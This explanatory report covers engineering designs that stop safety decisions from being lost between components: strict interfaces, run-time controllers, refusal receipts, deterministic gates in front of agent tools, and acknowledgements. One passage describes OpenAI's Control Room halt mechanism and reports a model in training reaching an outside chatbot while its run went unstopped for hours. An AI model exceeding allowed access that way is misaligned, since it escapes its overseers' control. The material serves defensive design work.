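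The audit was straightforward where the log contained both the decision and the outcome. When switched on, the language-model reviewer examined 1,628 referred texts and suggested allowing 93 of them. All 93 stayed in the queue for a person because a condition in the next component rejected every suggestion. This may have been intentional, since the design treats the reviewer's verdicts as hints. The records also show which texts the condition held back. The reviewer had judged 90 of the 93 harmless, but only 57 of those were harmless and the other 33 were attacks.

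### What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. As Abak summarises it, the article ties this logging to traceability and monitoring. It does not expressly require a record of whether one component applied another's decision. A company that logs its flags but not its holds might argue that it complies, although a regulator could reply that such a log doesn't make the system traceable. The European Union has postponed the duty through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices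 and lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500 does not list refund screening among the areas covered, so the retailer would probably have to keep these records for its own protection rather than because of Article 12.

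## Which designs keep a decision from being dropped, and what do they cost?

Reconciliation finds a lost hold only after the payment component has missed it, and by then the bank may have sent the money. Some designs intervene earlier, either while engineers build the program or when a component acts. Others correct the loss soon afterwards.

### Compile-time checks and strict interfaces

In the programming language Rust, a programmer can mark a function "must_use", and the compiler warns about every call that discards the function's result. C++ has had an equivalent, "nodiscard", since 2017. Marking the risk checker in either way would expose a caller that runs it and discards its result. Go has no such mark, but errcheck, a linter (a program that searches source code for likely mistakes), reports error values that the caller never examines.

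These checks add almost no overhead. By default, the compilers only issue a warning, which is easy to overlook among hundreds of others, so a team should configure the build to fail instead. Marking every function would produce many false alarms, so it is better to mark only the functions that return decisions.

Strict interfaces catch mismatched names and missing fields. If the payment service requires a field called "risk_flag" and rejects unknown fields, a message containing "riskFlag" fails at once. Strictness also makes upgrades harder, because a sender that adds a field breaks every receiver that hasn't been updated. Protocol Buffers, a widely used message format from Google, avoids this problem by letting receivers accept unknown fields. In its third version, however, a missing true-or-false field normally reads as "false", so a lost hold would look the same as a decision not to hold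 the payment. A reasonable compromise is to be strict only about decisions. The field could take the values "unset", "hold" and "pay", with "unset" as the default, and the payment service could refuse to act on "unset".

None of this catches a value that the program reads and then doesn't act on:

```
decision = risk_checker.evaluate(request)
log(request.id, decision)
payments.pay(request)
```

The caller uses the result, so the compiler reports nothing. A better design makes the payment function require a second input, a "clearance" for that particular request, which only the checker can create. Code that skips the checker has no clearance to pass, so it doesn't compile. But the compiler can guarantee this only within a single program. If the checker and the payment component are separate services, something has to verify at runtime that the clearance is valid and still current.

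### An executor that needs a current decision

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) specifies a run-time check of this kind. In its example, an agent that handles insurance claims may approve those below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which makes the approval stale. A stale approval is a different fault from a dropped decision, but an executor that refuses to act without a current decision protects against both.

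Their controller keeps the approval separate from an "allowance", which is permission to act on it now. When the controller grants an allowance, it stores every input it relied on, such as the amount, the approver's authority and the version of the policy. A later change to any of these inputs cancels the allowance permanently, even if the old value returns. The connector checks with the controller immediately before carrying out each action.

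The resulting guarantee, called the dispatch invariant, is that whenever the system dispatches an irreversible or externally binding action within its scope, a current decision record permits that action. The proof depends on four assumptions.

1. Complete interception: every such action passes through the controller because of who holds the credentials, and not merely by convention.
2. Authoritative ingestion: every event that bears on a decision, including an expiry, enters the log before the system dispatches a later action that depends on it.
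3. Immutable records: the log only grows, and nobody alters past entries, stored values or versions of the rules.
4. Defined dispatch: no new event can enter the log between the final check and the dispatch.

The proof is short given these assumptions, so most of the engineering work is in meeting them. The retailer's system doesn't meet the first one, because its payment component can issue payments without approval.

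The invariant covers only the moment when the connector sends the request, so it doesn't establish that the action was executed. The network may lose the request, or the bank may reject it. The facts may also change before the bank completes the transfer. If the bank pays but its confirmation gets lost, a valid retry can pay the customer twice, so Bhadane and colleagues attach an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeat. Like Fatmi's coverage measure, the invariant checks only whether each action has a corresponding decision, so it still holds if the connector never sends a refund that the controller allowed.

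Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 handwritten cases through the controller and through a simpler system that checks each proposal once. In 15 cases, an approval became invalid after it was granted. The controller identified all 15, held 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already gone out. The simpler system caught none because it had no means of checking again. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a system that re-ran its policy at dispatch could catch many of the same changes.

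The protection required more human work. The controller sent 14 of 43 proposed actions (33 percent) to a person, compared with 5 (12 percent) for the simpler system. It also held one sound action needlessly because the amount had changed, even though it was still within the same limit. In a stress test full of irrelevant events, a version that treated every change to a case as relevant made 74 repeat decisions, while the selective version made none. However, with the selective version, an input missing from the stored list can change without cancelling the allowance.

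### Receipts for refused actions

When an executor refuses an action, the refusal is a new decision that has to reach the component that proposed the action. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) addresses this for AI planners that manage mobile networks. One planner might propose putting a radio cell to sleep to save energy while another changes the same equipment.

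Every refusal in the design returns a typed receipt that identifies the attempt, gives a reason code, lists the rules the proposal violated, and states whether and when the planner may retry. If a number was out of range, the receipt includes the acceptable range. The executor evaluates a new attempt only if something relevant has changed, for example if the planner has repaired a field named in the receipt. It allows three retries by default, and two resubmissions in a row without progress send the matter to a person.

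Liu and colleagues tested this offline with scripted planners and three types of refused request, using 720 of each. When a request was repairable, a planner that resubmitted it unchanged never succeeded in 24 attempts, while planners that read the receipts repaired every request within three evaluations. When a request could never succeed, a planner with receipts but no retry limit was still trying after 24 attempts in half the cases. With retry limits, every such request ended after at most two evaluations. Receipts were less useful when the obstacle was temporary. Blind resubmission then succeeded every time and was slightly faster, though it needed up to 16 evaluations instead of two.

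In a separate radio emulation, a scripted controller sometimes had a command refused because the network's configuration had changed. When it recalculated and resent the command immediately, 89.9 percent of data transfers arrived on time, compared with 77.3 percent when it waited for its next scheduled decision. Resending added about three commands to every 55. This controller didn't read the receipts, so the gain comes from responding quickly to a refusal. Liu and colleagues leave tests with several language-model planners to future work. Such a planner might ignore a receipt like any other message, but code would still enforce the retry limit.

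### Deterministic gates in front of permissive tools

A gate is a simpler form of executor check. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) placed gates in front of the tools in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent's instructions contain the airline's policy, but the tools enforce only part of it, so they can carry out a well-formed call that the policy forbids. Without gates, 78 percent of the failures by an agent running GPT-4o-mini left the database in the wrong state with no tool error.

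Each gate is a short piece of ordinary code that reads the proposed call and the database before the call changes anything. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules forbid. The other three cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent has not read. When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

| Tasks | Success without gates | Success with gates |
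|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o-mini, 250 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Airline, GPT-4o-mini, 750 new runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2, 250 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Retail, 64 runs | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Function-calling benchmark (BFCL), 200 entries | 52.5% | 51.0% |

Most of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the 26 airline tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent, while the 5-point rise on the other 24 could be noise. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8 to 26 percent.

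Gates didn't help in the last two rows of the table. The retail tools already check their own preconditions and return an error, so a gate repeats those checks. The drop in retail is within the noise, but much of it comes from a bug that made the gates block corrected calls the tools would have accepted. In the function-calling benchmark, the gate never fired. Even on the airline tasks, a block doesn't guarantee success. On one task, the same gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and all five runs failed.

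An audit against the benchmark's reference solutions found that all 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were correct, but 40 of the 42 blocks by the baggage gate stopped a change that the reference solution includes. The team tested the gates on the same 50 tasks it had used to write them, and it did not repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment. Part of the gain may come from the explanations that accompany the blocks.

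Reddy and colleagues don't separate runs in which the model misjudged the policy from runs in which it judged correctly but acted against that judgment. A gate stops the forbidden call in both cases. In one task, the user lies to obtain a cancellation. Earlier models solved it in all 16 attempts with the gates and at most once in 16 without them. Here the gates protected against a wrong decision, because the model believed the lie. A gate cannot help when an agent should have acted but did nothing, because there is no call to inspect.

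### Acknowledgement from the endpoint

To detect a missing action, the sender of a decision needs an answer from the component that should carry it out. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued more generally that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection, so guarantees from the system in between can't replace a check at the ends.

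"End-to-End Arguments in System Design", by Saltzer and colleagues, uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. Even if the network delivers every packet intact, a faulty disk or memory buffer can corrupt the file. The receiving computer therefore has to read back its stored copy, calculate a checksum and compare it with the sender's. The paper describes a real network that checked data on each hop between gateways but not inside them. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time this corrupted an operating system's source files.

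"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a problem with acknowledgements on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The network told the sender when a message had reached the destination computer, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the destination had acted on the message. In the refund system, the useful acknowledgement therefore comes from the payment component after it has placed the hold, not from the message queue that delivered the order.

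This requires an extra message per decision and a timer in the checker. If no acknowledgement arrives, either the hold or the acknowledgement could have been lost, so the checker has to resend the hold. Resending a hold is harmless, but resending a payment order needs an idempotency key.

### Loops that correct the difference

A system can keep a statement of how things should be and repeatedly compare it with how they are, instead of tracking each order. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across many servers, works this way. An engineer declares that three copies of a program should be running. A controller repeatedly counts the running copies and starts or stops copies until there are three. If an order to start the third copy is lost, the next count is still two, so the controller tries again.

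The retailer could keep a list of refunds that should be on hold, compare it with the payment system every minute, and add any missing holds. Each missing hold would then be added within about a minute, whatever caused the loss. That is soon enough if the bank pays in hourly batches, but not if it pays immediately.

A loop can also hide the fault it repairs. If the ordinary connection between the checker and the payment component fails completely, the loop will place all 250 holds a day, and nobody will notice until the loop stops too. The team should count the loop's corrections and treat a rising count as an alarm. Employees have to lift holds by changing the list, since the loop will restore any hold they remove directly. The loop must also read the state that determines payments. If it compared the list with a database field that the payment component ignores, it would find no mismatch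 even when payments that should be held were going out.

### OpenAI's 35-second limit

Acknowledgements and loops both need a deadline after which a missing effect counts as a failure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system with a published deadline. The system can stop any job that runs models in the company's research infrastructure, and it halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* dates the announcement to 9 November 2026.

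Each job obtains an identifier from Control Room and sends it with every request to an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier, and the engines then refuse the job's requests. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the check is in the engines because researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it often, whereas all jobs share a few uniform paths through the engines. A job with faulty code therefore can't ignore the halt.

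The 35-second limit exists because the system caches permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests, so an engine may act on an old permission after a halt order has arrived. This would violate the fourth assumption of the dispatch invariant, but for no more than 35 seconds, and OpenAI is working to reduce the limit to zero. The company also sweeps continuously for engines that somebody has started without the check, which addresses the first assumption. Engineers can easily test a published limit by halting a harmless job and timing its last output.

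Control Room starts timing only when it receives the order. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. These accounts don't establish whether the monitor issued a halt order that got lost or never issued one. A limit on delivery time would help only if an order was issued and lost.

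### When should a check fail open?

If Control Room goes down, the engines refuse all requests, so the design is fail-closed. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail-open so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate work. If a gate crashes, the software records the error and lets the call through. The choice also affects lost decisions, because the acting component often can't distinguish a missing response from one the checker never sent.

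A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let $p$ be the share of requests that the check ought to stop, $L$ the loss from letting one of them through, and $D$ the cost of delaying a legitimate request. While the check is broken, failing open costs $pL$ per request on average and failing closed costs $(1-p)D$. Failing closed is cheaper when

$$\frac{L}{D} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The retailer's reviewers would refuse 1 percent of all refunds, so $p$ is 0.01 and the right-hand side is 99. If delaying a legitimate refund costs 50 cents in complaints and staff time, failing closed saves money when the average bad refund costs the retailer more than $49.50. For small refunds, the retailer should probably fail open and review the unchecked payments later.

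The case for failing closed is stronger when harm is irreversible, because $L$ is higher, and when attackers are present. If a fraudster can crash the checker, $p$ will be much higher during an outage than on a normal day. Long outages favour failing open, since a refund that is a week late loses more goodwill than one that is an hour late. In a hospital or a vehicle, the delay itself may be dangerous, and failing closed may not be safe.

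Strict checks also cause false alarms, even when nothing has crashed. In the radio emulation by Liu and colleagues, one guard blocked all 259 attempts to send a command while another source had exclusive use of the equipment. But it also blocked 368 requests from the source that had exclusive use, and the completion rate for ordinary requests fell by 8 percentage points. In an extreme case, the miscalibrated Springdrift gate blocked every response. People may weaken or switch off a check that blocks too much of their work, as Uber did when it suppressed emergency braking for fear of false alarms.

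A system can use different rules for different actions. When the executor designed by Liu and colleagues can't fetch further evidence, it may still release reversible actions of moderate risk, subject to a stricter limit, but it rejects any action for which that evidence is mandatory. The retailer could let refunds under $20 through during an outage and queue the rest. Every unchecked payment should raise an alert, because otherwise the fail-open path will become another silent failure.

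### Does every added check create another connection that can break?

Checks can also fail silently, as the 67 governance checks in Wu's assistant did for months. When a central check fails, it can take down healthy services. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a faulty change in July 2025 to a control system meant mainly for low-priority work. That system also managed some live services, and errors in ChatGPT's search rose significantly for about 35 minutes. The system was not a safety check, but a shared safety check could fail in the same way.

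The harm from an extra connection depends on what the system does when a message is lost. Suppose each decision crosses five connections that each lose one message in 1,000, so about 0.5 percent of decisions are lost. If the retailer pays unless a "hold" arrives, it loses about one of its 250 holds a day, and nobody notices. If it pays only when a "pay" arrives, it loses about 49 of its 9,750 approvals a day, and those customers wait until a retry succeeds. A sixth connection would add one unnoticed loss every four days in the first design, or about ten delayed refunds a day in the second. The delays are more frequent, but customers will report them, and retries can fix most of them.

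The objection is therefore strongest against checks that can only veto. It is weaker against an end-to-end acknowledgement, since it covers every connection along the route, including any that engineers add later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the usual argument for several layers of protection, that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This works only to the extent that the layers fail independently, so a second check adds no protection if it reads the same broken field as the first.

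Sometimes the best repair is to remove a connection between components. Reddy and colleagues recommend putting a policy inside the tool where possible, as the retail tools in their benchmark do. The retailer's payment component could check simple rules in the same database transaction that releases the money, so no message could get lost between the rule and the payment. But if several tools contain copies of a rule, the retailer has to update them all when its policy changes, and a decision that needs a reviewer's judgment still has to come from outside the payment component.
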